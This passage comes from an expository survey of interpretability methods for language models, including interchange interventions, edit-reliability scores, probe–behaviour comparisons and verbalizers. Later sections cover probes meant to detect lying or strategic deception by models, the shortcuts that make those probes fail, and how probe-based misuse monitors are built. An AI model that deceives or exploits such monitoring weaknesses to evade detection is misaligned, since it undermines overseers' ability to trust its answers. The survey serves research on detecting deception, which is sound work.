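2. Choose a layer and a word, and start with an arbitrary direction v of length 1.
3. Run the model on two sentences, a base and a source. Measure how far each vector extends along v, giving p_base and p_source.
4. Change the base vector from h to h + (p_source − p_base)v. It now matches the source along v and is otherwise unchanged.
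5. Let the model finish, and compare its verb with the one the algorithm would give if N had the source's value.
6. Adjust v so that the expected verb becomes more likely, keeping the model's own weights fixed. Repeat this with many pairs, including pairs with the same number, for which the verb should stay the same.
7. Test the final direction on new pairs. The percentage of outputs that match the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy.

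If a single direction is not enough, the search can use several. Unlike a probe, which learns to match labels, the search learns to control the model's output, so its accuracy is direct evidence about whether the model uses the property. Wu and colleagues say that at 100 per cent accuracy, the algorithm is a faithful explanation of the network's behaviour under the interventions performed. They report values around 85 per cent for the language model Alpaca on a simple reasoning task.

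### The dormant pathway

A search that rewards control over the output may find a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a tiny network that receives a number x, computes three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs 2 times the second plus the third, so its output is always x. The first activation has no effect on the output. The second, which they call dormant, could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

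Suppose that the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching along different directions gives:

| Patch | First activation | Second activation | Third activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First activation only | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second activation only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Third activation only | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Direction midway between the first and second | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

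The last patch works even though neither of the activations it changes normally carries the signal. The first activation differs between the inputs, so the two vectors differ along the midway direction. Changing the base vector along that direction also changes the second activation, which turns on the dormant pathway. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly conclude that the network stores x in this direction, which it never uses.

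Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. Each of their sentences names two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeats one name in an unfinished clause such as "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal which name is repeated, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but had seemed to contribute very little.

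Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in that block that strongly affected the answer. Patching along it removed an average of 46.7 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name, whereas patching the entire block slightly increased the preference. Makelov and colleagues then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on the block's output. If the remaining part alone had produced the effect, patching along it should have worked about as well, but the effect fell to 13.5 per cent. For comparison, they found a direction in the residual stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs so far. Its effect was 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse the preference on average, and was still 127.5 per cent after the same correction.

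The block can contain many such directions. It has 3,072 hidden activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so a subspace of at least 2,304 dimensions has no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the block may instead contain two copies of the signal whose effects normally cancel out. They consider this unlikely because it would have to be true of nearly every feed-forward block between two communicating components.

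Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and think these directions reflect how networks distribute information. They show that the correction also weakens the effect of patching the third activation in the tiny network, even though everyone agrees that this activation carries the signal. Removing the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

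That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. If the direction is rescaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 again. The midway direction becomes the same direction when it is corrected and rescaled in this way, so it also gives 5. In this network, the correction therefore can't be used to distinguish the real pathway from the dormant one. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the example, because rotating the hidden layer would swap the two directions. They argue that such a simple rotation wouldn't work in GPT-2, where it would have to mix activations from different components.

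The two groups also disagree about the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which Wu and colleagues call a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often spread a signal over several components, so a component that accounts for nearly half the preference matters even if patching it alone seldom changes the answer.

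The example shows that being able to control a model's output does not establish how the model normally produces it. The patched network has a second activation of 2, a value that no input could give it. Patching the whole block for comparison is a useful further check, because it replaces the activations with a set that the model actually produced.

### Flexible alignments and unfamiliar activations

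Distributed alignment search normally looks for straight directions. A network may not store every property linearly, so a researcher might want to allow curved or more complicated arrangements. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map between activations and the algorithm's variables is unrestricted, then under certain assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm.

If each input produces a different vector, a sufficiently powerful map can identify the input from the vector and compute the algorithm's variables itself. To simulate a change in one of those variables, it can produce whatever vector makes the network give the required output. Perfect accuracy would then be little evidence about how the network works. This resembles the argument that every layer has the same mutual information with a property. The dispute over simple and complex probes therefore applies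 to interchange interventions too. Their results are informative only if the family of maps is restricted, and the researcher has to justify the restriction.

Even with a linear map, an edited vector may be unlike any the model normally produces. With α = 4, AlterRep pushes a word's vector much further along the edited directions than it originally extended. When Tucker and colleagues used dropout probes to supply the correct parse to their question-answering model, its answers improved, but the most extreme edits, made with the highest dropout rates, helped less. They suspect that those edits produced vectors unlike the ones the model normally processes. If such an edit changes the output as predicted, the later layers can respond to the property, but they may not respond the same way to the vectors they normally receive.

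### Scoring the edits

A failed edit can mean that the model doesn't use a property or that the edit didn't change it. A successful edit may have worked by changing something else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measure both risks with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the edits. Completeness is how fully an intervention changes its target, and intervention selectivity is how far it leaves other properties alone. (Probe selectivity, from Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, is a different quantity.)

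Both scores compare probability distributions by their total variation distance, δ, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The scores are:

completeness of a replacement = 1 − δ(after, goal)

completeness of an erasure = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) δ(after, uniform)

intervention selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before) / m

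In the first two, "after" is the validation probe's prediction for the target property following the edit. A replacement should give the new value a probability of 1, while an erasure should give each of the k values a probability of 1/k. In the third, "before" and "after" are the predictions for a property that should not change, and m is the largest possible change, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

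If the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 after an edit from singular to plural, the edit's completeness is 0.9. If the same prediction followed an erasure, it would be 0.4 away from an even split, and completeness would be 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the singular-to-plural edit also lowers the probe's probability of "plural" for a nearby noun from 0.8 to 0.6, the prediction has moved 0.2 out of a possible m = 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

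Canby and colleagues define reliability as the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), R = 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either score is low. An edit that did nothing would be perfectly selective but would have low reliability. The replacement in the example has a reliability of 0.82.

They applied the scores to BERT on sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door". The target was the number of the subject, and the property to preserve was the number of the noun just before the gap. These are the results for the last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

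| Method | Type | Completeness | Intervention selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear replacement | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Nonlinear replacement | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

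The nonlinear methods follow the gradient of an MLP probe, with a limit on how far any activation may move. No method was reliable at every layer, but the nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers.

More reliable edits also tended to affect BERT's behaviour more. BERT originally chose the correct verb 98.6 per cent of the time, and at most settings AlterRep reduced this to almost zero. A successful replacement should have this effect, because a model that uses the opposite grammatical number should choose the wrong verb every time.

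The gap between AlterRep and INLP is surprising because both used the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasure itself. A vector edited from singular to plural corresponds to a real sentence, with "boys" in place of "boy", but a vector with number erased corresponds to no sentence, because no English noun lacks number. The validation probes may therefore predict poorly on erased vectors. If so, a low completeness score for an erasure may reflect the probe's errors as well as number information that the model could still use.

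Canby and colleagues argue that critics of causal probing, including Kumar and colleagues, had mostly studied linear erasure, and that the worst problems with that method don't extend to replacing a property's value. Their evidence comes from one model and one grammatical task, and they tested only one property that the intervention should have preserved, so the selectivity scores might not reflect damage to anything else.

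Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, use the same scores to evaluate edits made without a probe. Their method, HDMI, raises the model's score for one word relative to another, such as "are" relative to "is". At the last layer, the model scores each word by multiplying the vector by that word's output weights, so HDMI moves the vector in the direction of the weights for "are" minus the weights for "is".

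On agreement sentences from Wikipedia, HDMI had a reliability of 0.87 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 0.89 in Pythia-70M. AlterRep scored 0.77 and 0.49, and the better of two nonlinear methods scored 0.47 and 0.61. HDMI was also the most reliable method on most of the other grammatical tasks.

These results are less useful for deciding whether a model uses number. HDMI edits the vector to make "are" more likely, so a switch to "are" isn't evidence that number determines the verb. The completeness score also shows that a validation probe usually classifies the edited vector as plural. Khorasani and colleagues don't use a probe to guide the edit, but they still depend on probes to evaluate it.

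That dependence limits all of these scores. If a model stores redundant copies of number, an edit might score as complete on a validation probe even though later layers read a copy that the edit didn't change. Selectivity has a similar weakness, because it only measures changes in properties that someone has chosen to monitor. In Khorasani and colleagues' experiments, all four methods had perfect selectivity in both models on one set of sentences. The monitored property was the kind of preposition that most recently preceded the verb, which may have been too easy to preserve to reveal any damage.

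## Whether probe accuracy tracks what models do

If a model uses a property that a probe decodes, the probe's score might predict how well the model handles tasks that depend on that property. Researchers can check this without altering activations by comparing the probe's score with the model's performance on those tasks.

### Grammar probes and grammatical choices

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared probe accuracy with behaviour in 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. In one pair, "The guests who conceal every waiter" continues with either "donate" or "donates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 pairs cover 13 grammatical phenomena.

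They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover a sentence's dependency tree, the set of links between each word and the word it depends on:

- The structural probe maps the words' vectors into a space where the squared distance between two words should equal the number of links between them in the tree.
- The orthogonal structural probe does the same, but with a constraint that makes it less prone to memorising its training trees.
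- The head-word probe picks out the word that each word depends on.

A probe's score is the share of links it gets right, so finding four out of six gives 0.67. Agarwal and colleagues trained the probes on newspaper text, chose a well-performing layer in each model, and applied the probes to BLiMP's grammatical sentences. They then fitted a straight line with one point per model:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score

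For the structural probe, β₁ was 0.133, so finding ten percentage points more links predicted a BLiMP score 1.3 points higher. The slope was not statistically significant (p = 0.117), and the probe scores explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP scores between models. The orthogonal probe predicted BLiMP scores no better, and the head-word probe's slope was zero. On subject–verb agreement, all three slopes were slightly negative and none was significant.

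The one exception was anaphor agreement, where a word such as "themselves" must match the noun it refers to. Scores on two of the three probes predicted accuracy there. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to predict how similar two words' static embeddings are, which has little to do with syntax. Its score predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms, so an isolated correlation between a probe's score and accuracy on a grammatical task may be a coincidence.

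They also looked at individual sentences from four difficult sets of pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the structural probe found the most important link, such as the one between "guests" and "donate", and whether the model preferred the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40 to 60 per cent of the time for most models, which is about what we would expect if they were unrelated. For example, if the probe and the model were each right on 60 per cent of pairs, independently of each other, both would be right on 36 per cent and both wrong on 16 per cent, so their results would match on 52 per cent.

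The comparison across models could have missed a weak relationship, because there were only 32 models and most had similar scores, with overall BLiMP accuracy ranging from roughly 78 to 86 per cent. The comparisons within each model are stronger evidence against a relationship. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models whose probe scores were significantly better on the sentences they judged correctly.

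Agarwal and colleagues show that a high score on these probes is a poor guide to a model's grammatical ability. They overstate this result when they conclude that it "preempts" the question of whether models use the syntax that probes find. All 32 models might use the link between subject and verb but store it in forms that a linear probe detects more easily in some models than in others. Probe scores would then fail to predict accuracy, even though removing the link would damage every model's choice of verb.

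### Which feature a fine-tuned model relies on

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) found a closer relationship between decodability and behaviour. The researchers were puzzled by an error BERT makes after fine-tuning on natural language inference. It judges that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because both sentences contain the same words, even though probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's representations with over 90 per cent accuracy.

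They studied a simple version of this problem, with a target feature t that always determines the correct label and a spurious feature s that usually accompanies it in training. Their hypothesis was that a model's choice between the two depends on how easy t is to extract compared with s, and on how many training examples contain s without t. They measured ease of extraction by description length, as Voita and Titov had, and calculated

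relative extractability = description length of s / description length of t

A higher ratio means that the target feature is easier to extract relative to the spurious one.

In the first experiment, a small LSTM classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target feature was the presence of the number 1, which took about 290 bits to describe, the network learned to ignore the 2s even when only one training example in a thousand contained a 2 without a 1. When the target feature was a match between the first and last numbers, which took about 398,000 bits to describe, the network kept using the 2s even when a large share of the examples were counterexamples.

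Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5, to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They built 20 datasets with different pairs of features. In one, the target feature was correct subject–verb agreement and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. Relative extractability and the number of counterexamples again predicted which feature a model would use, with statistically significant correlations.

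Several differences between the studies help explain their opposite results. Agarwal and colleagues compared one kind of information across many models, whereas Lovering and colleagues compared competing features and controlled how much evidence the training data gave for each. Lovering and colleagues' synthetic features also differed in description length by a factor of more than a thousand, while the models' probe scores in the BLiMP study were close together.

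An ordinary probe leaves the language model frozen, but Lovering and colleagues updated all of the network's weights when they calculated description length. Their measure therefore reflects how quickly the network itself learns to detect a feature during fine-tuning, which makes it less surprising that it predicts what the network learns when two features compete. Their result is weaker evidence that a frozen probe's accuracy would predict behaviour.

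*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) studied RoBERTa models pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words. It distinguishes learning to represent a linguistic feature from learning that the feature matters, and notes that fine-tuning data are often consistent with more than one rule. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found that models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning also favour easily extracted features. Ease of extraction therefore seems most useful for predicting what a model will learn next, given what its training data reward.

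### When a probe is right and the model is wrong

Probes sometimes recover a correct answer from a model that gives the wrong one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) asked language models about fictional worlds where cause and effect contradict common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe on questions that agree with common sense, then tested it on 80 that do not. Across eight models, the probe recovered the answer supported by the story at least 96.9 per cent of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35 to 53 per cent of the time, and the larger models were no better.

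Much of the gap came from how the question was asked. One version of Qwen scored 0.263 when asked whether one thing caused another, and 0.988 when asked to choose between two arrows labelled A and B. So the model could use the information in the story, but didn't reliably use it to answer "yes" or "no".

The probe may have recovered the answer even if the model had not worked it out, because the story in the prompt implies the answer and a representation that preserves the story could be enough. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the original labels were partly confounded with the format of the question. In one stricter test, they left two kinds of question out of the probe's training data. The probe's accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3 per cent, while the model answered every question correctly, so in this case the probe would have been a much worse guide to the model's abilities than the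 model's answers were.

Changing the size of the activation along the probe-related direction changed the model's accuracy by at most 2.5 points. Replacing the whole activation vector with the one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57 per cent of the wrong answers. But this replacement took place at layer 27 of a 28-layer model, so it may have carried over the other question's answer along with any information about causes.

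Part of the problem is deciding what counts as a model's output. Before a language model chooses a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, or logit. A probe can outperform the chosen word even if the scores contain all the information that the probe found. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show this with a small example. The correct label Z is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the model's last representation R is a copy of Z, and its scores for the two labels are 0 and Z − 2:

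| Correct label | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Model's choice | Probability given to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.27 |

The model always chooses 0, so it is wrong whenever the correct label is 1. A probe on R is right every time, including when the model is wrong. The scores also reveal the label, because the second score is −2 in one case and −1 in the other. The information is lost only when the model picks the highest score. The entropy of Z is 0 bits given R, 0 bits given the scores, and 1 bit given only the model's choice.

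To find out whether a real model loses information earlier, a researcher therefore has to compare a decoder trained on R with one trained on the scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha did this with Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt assigned tasks to six names, added distracting text, and asked for one name's task. On 193 prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the decoder trained on R was right 14.0 per cent of the time and the decoder trained on the scores 18.1 per cent. They found no sign that R held more information, but guessing among the six tasks would be right 16.7 per cent of the time, so neither decoder worked well enough to settle the question.

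On another set of prompts, a probe at the layer chosen as best for it found the right task in 225 of the model's 272 errors. In 78 of those cases, the model had given the right task a probability of at least one in six. In a related experiment, moving the activations towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while moving them the same distance in a random direction corrected 21. The later layers can therefore respond to this information, even when it does not lead to the right answer without intervention.

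In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues measured how much information unrelated to the question survives in the scores a model gives to possible next words. They showed pictures to models that process both images and text and asked whether a particular object was present. In one experiment with Qwen3-VL-8B, they asked about something other than people and used a linear probe to detect whether the photograph contained a person. The probe was 94 per cent accurate on the best hidden layer, 92 per cent accurate on the scores for more than 400 words, and no better than chance on the scores for "yes" and "no".

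Information about people was present almost in full at the model's output, even though the model didn't need it to answer the question. So even a probe trained on the output scores can find properties that have no bearing on the answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues treat this mainly as a privacy risk. This result also makes "the model knows more than it says" a weak conclusion, because a one-word answer always leaves out most of what a probe can recover.

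### Probes for truth

Much recent interest in probing comes from the hope of detecting false or dishonest answers. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones on topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then tested them on topics left out of training. The probes were accurate enough to suggest that language models have a general representation of truth.

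Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, but accuracy fell to 37 to 41 per cent, worse than guessing, on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes seem to have given a negated statement much the same score as the original. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

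They also tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that Burns and colleagues designed to find truth without labels. It trains a probe on pairs made up of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻. If p is the probability of truth that the probe assigns, its loss on a pair is

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from giving both statements 0.5. But a probe that gives 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it also has a loss of zero. The probe did roughly this on the last layer, where it gave ordinary statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, and its accuracy was 55 per cent. CCS includes a step meant to hide which sentences contain a negation, but it did not work here.

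Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better data would not fully solve the problem. Researchers can label only statements whose truth is clear to them, and such statements tend to share other properties. A probe that detected whether a sentence was true and commonly believed, or whether it appeared in textbooks, would do just as well on the training data. Methods that don't use labels have a similar problem, because the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not, also equals 1.

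Even an accurate probe may not reveal what a model believes. One analogy is a person who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. The analogy applies Harding's criterion of use to truth.

Later work has weakened the objection about negation more than the conceptual ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes generalized to negated statements on none of the six topics for Llama-2-7B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Results also depend on the layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly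 backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

These probes also respond to more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* compared published truth probes with classifiers given only the words of each statement. After training on statements about cities, including negated ones, the word classifier was 50 per cent accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations, while the probes were 96 and 99 per cent accurate on two sizes of Llama 2. But when the probes were trained on statements that one number was larger than another and tested on statements that one was smaller, their accuracy was 7 per cent on the 13-billion-parameter model and 55 per cent on the 70-billion-parameter one.

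Probes' performance still varies by topic. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) argues that representations of truthfulness depend on superficial resemblance to familiar text. In one test, a probe's AUROC was 0.84 on anatomy questions and 0.61 on abstract algebra questions (0.5 is chance). *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that negation and a change of dataset reduced probes' performance on medical questions, but switching between formal and informal language mostly didn't. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of probe on 16 models and concluded that only one kind was robust, transferable and relevant to the models' behaviour.

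### Probes for deception

Detecting deception is harder than detecting falsehood, because whether a statement is deceptive depends on what the model would otherwise say. In early work, probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new examples of strategic deception. More recent studies have reported average AUROCs of about 0.37, meaning the probes tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than deceptive ones.

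*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers an explanation for truth probes that score below chance. If the model is told to answer truthfully in every training example, the true answer is always the prescribed answer, so a probe for truth and a probe for the prescribed answer have the same labels and are the same probe. When the instructions prescribe a false answer, the two sets of labels are opposites. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 for truth must then have 0.1 for the prescribed answer, and the training data don't favor either result over the reverse. In one test, two probes were both perfect on new examples like those in training, but scored 0.080 and 0.986 when the true and prescribed answers differed. A score below chance therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped representing truth.

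von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on three language models. They had the models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. That is a choice about what the probe ought to detect, since an actor who says that the earth is flat isn't usually lying.

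At first, each false answer came with the character's prompt and each true answer with the ordinary one, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They therefore also placed both answers after the same character's prompt. Three further tests made truth conflict with something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt made the false answer more probable than the true one.
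- **Persona belief.** The prompt described a character who privately held a false belief.
- **Compliance.** The false answer followed a formatting instruction and the true one broke it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's two possible answers were "(13)" and "[11]".

These are the AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
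|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
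| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe in the table looks useful in the first column but fails the compliance test. These probes had apparently learned, at least partly, to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The new probe's training data included questions where following the instructions meant giving the wrong answer, so its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 with the same prompt is better evidence, because the probe had not been trained on these characters.

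von Klinski and colleagues expect that other confounders remain. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three special tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's prompt.

A perfect truth probe would still miss some deception. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some open models can reliably mislead people without stating anything false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) also questions whether one detector could cover every case. Across 2,000 probes, the design of the system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, more than the training data or the layer. Choosing the best single probe raised the AUROC by 0.032, whereas choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The larger gain depended on choosing probes after the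 results were known, but experiments on synthetic data suggest that developers could achieve much of it in advance if they knew which type of deception to expect.

### Monitors for misuse

Probes have had more practical success in detecting dangerous requests. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper on using them to monitor conversations for misuse, and both companies have deployed such systems. A probe adds little computation because it reads activations that the model already computes. It can therefore check every conversation and pass the suspicious ones to a language model classifier, which is slower and uses more computation.

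In Anthropic's system, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a second stage that combines its score with that of another classifier. The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The system refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and needs about a fortieth of the computing power of a different classifier from the same paper, which evaluates each reply together with the preceding conversation. Google DeepMind's probes did at least as well as a prompted Gemini model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind put much of its work into keeping the probes accurate on conversations unlike those in their training data.

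### What a detector needs

A probe can be a useful detector without evidence that the model uses the information the probe reads. Suppose a model stores two copies of the information that a request concerns a dangerous chemical, and uses only one of them to write its answer. A probe that reads the other copy would give a false account of how the model produced the answer, but it could still be excellent at detecting such requests. An explanation has to identify information the model uses, while a detector's score only has to correlate with what it is meant to detect in the conditions where people rely on it.

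A detector should therefore be tested on new data from those conditions, including cases chosen so that likely shortcuts fail. The lie detectors in the table would have passed a test on data like the first column, but they failed the compliance test. That failure matters whether or not the model uses the direction they read, because a monitor that cannot distinguish dishonesty from disobedience will miss lies that a user has asked for.

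This defence works best when people can check the labels. A reviewer can read a flagged conversation and decide whether it contains a dangerous request, so the operator can measure the probe's errors and retrain it. But people want truth probes partly for statements whose truth they don't know. The only direct evidence is then the probe's accuracy on statements that are easy to check, and Levinstein and Herrmann argue that many properties other than truth would produce the same accuracy.

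In such cases, evidence that a model uses a representation also matters for detection. If a model needs a representation to produce its answers, further training can't easily remove it without affecting those answers. An unused copy, like the traces of the letter c in Ravichander and colleagues' network, can change or disappear without affecting performance. But use doesn't guarantee a good detector. Removing a truth probe's direction changed some of Gemma's answers in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, but a model could use that direction for something that only sometimes coincides with truth.

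The defence also doesn't cover using a probe's score to explain why a model gave an answer. A high score from a reliable deception probe may justify examining the answer more closely, but it doesn't show that the model represented the answer as false and gave it anyway. A developer who retrained the model on that assumption might be correcting a fault it didn't have.

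## Describing activations in words, and models reporting on themselves

A probe can only detect a property that a researcher has thought to label. If a model answers an English question in Russian, its developers may not know which property to look for. A verbalizer is a language model that describes the activations of another model, the target, in words, so it may reveal something nobody had thought to test.

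### How a verbalizer works

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. A researcher runs the target on "The keys to the cabinet" and saves its vector for "cabinet". She then runs the copy on a prompt such as "The subject of the sentence is", replaces one of the copy's vectors with the saved one, and reads the copy's completion. If the two models differ, she first has to fit a map that converts the target's vectors into the verbalizer's format.

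LatentQA trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations. The text that produced the activations determines the correct answers. For example, the activations might come from a conversation about paradoxes in quantum mechanics, and the question might be how the assistant engages the user. Activation oracles add other tasks to this training, such as reproducing the text that preceded an activation.

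A verbalizer resembles a very powerful probe. Both decode a frozen model's activations, but a linear probe has only a few thousand weights, while a verbalizer has billions and has already learned a great deal about grammar and the world. If the vector for "cabinet" preserves the earlier words, a verbalizer could recover them and infer that the subject is plural, even if the target model had not. Control tasks would not reveal this, because they detect probes that memorise random labels, and a verbalizer can parse a sentence without memorising labels.

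### Do verbalizers convey privileged information?

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information about a model that someone can get by inspecting its internal states but not through black-box access, such as prompting. A description without privileged information may be correct, but researchers could have learned everything in it without the activations.

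Li and colleagues began with questions that earlier papers had used to evaluate verbalizers. Each asks for a fact about something named in the input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. The verbalizers received the target's activations and the question. For comparison, the same language model received only the input text and the question. These are the proportions of correct answers, averaged over six kinds of fact:

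| Target and verbalizer | Text only | LatentQA | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Patchscopes did badly even though Li and colleagues inserted the vector at every layer of the verbalizer in turn and gave credit if any of the resulting answers was right. With Llama, LatentQA beat the text-only model on two kinds of fact, athletes' sports and their positions. But an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens, which favoured LatentQA because its training teaches the model to answer briefly.

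A good score on these questions therefore can't show whether a verbalizer conveys privileged information or relies on the input text. Li and colleagues tested whether a verbalizer could answer the questions by relying on the input text. They trained another model to rebuild that text from the activations at layer 15, then gave the rebuilt text to an ordinary Llama. It answered correctly 64 per cent of the time on average, the same as LatentQA. When the rebuilding model had only one token's vector, Llama did better than Patchscopes on three kinds of fact and worse on the other three.

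The most informative experiments gave the two models different knowledge. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people and interviews with them, but did not show this material to the verbalizer. There were three versions:

- **Typical attributes.** The attributes were ones that people with such names often have. LatentQA named the right country 72 per cent of the time, but the text-only model, which had never encountered these people either, managed 36 per cent.
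- **Shuffled attributes.** Li and colleagues redistributed the attributes at random. LatentQA's accuracy on countries fell to 3 per cent. The verbalizers' answers fitted the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned, which suggests that they were guessing from the names.
- **Invented names and attributes.** LatentQA and Patchscopes both scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts.

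Training the verbalizer on the invented people raised LatentQA's average accuracy to 0.24, about the same as a linear probe's. But when the target was an ordinary Llama that had no information about these people, the average was 0.27. A verbalizer that reported only information from the target should have scored about zero.

LatentQA's training may partly explain these failures. The text that produced the activations always contains or implies the right answer, so the verbalizer can succeed by recovering that text, without reporting facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues suggest a better test, using inputs that the two models answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading the target's knowledge from them.

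### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a verbalizer that learns without question-and-answer pairs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the target together:

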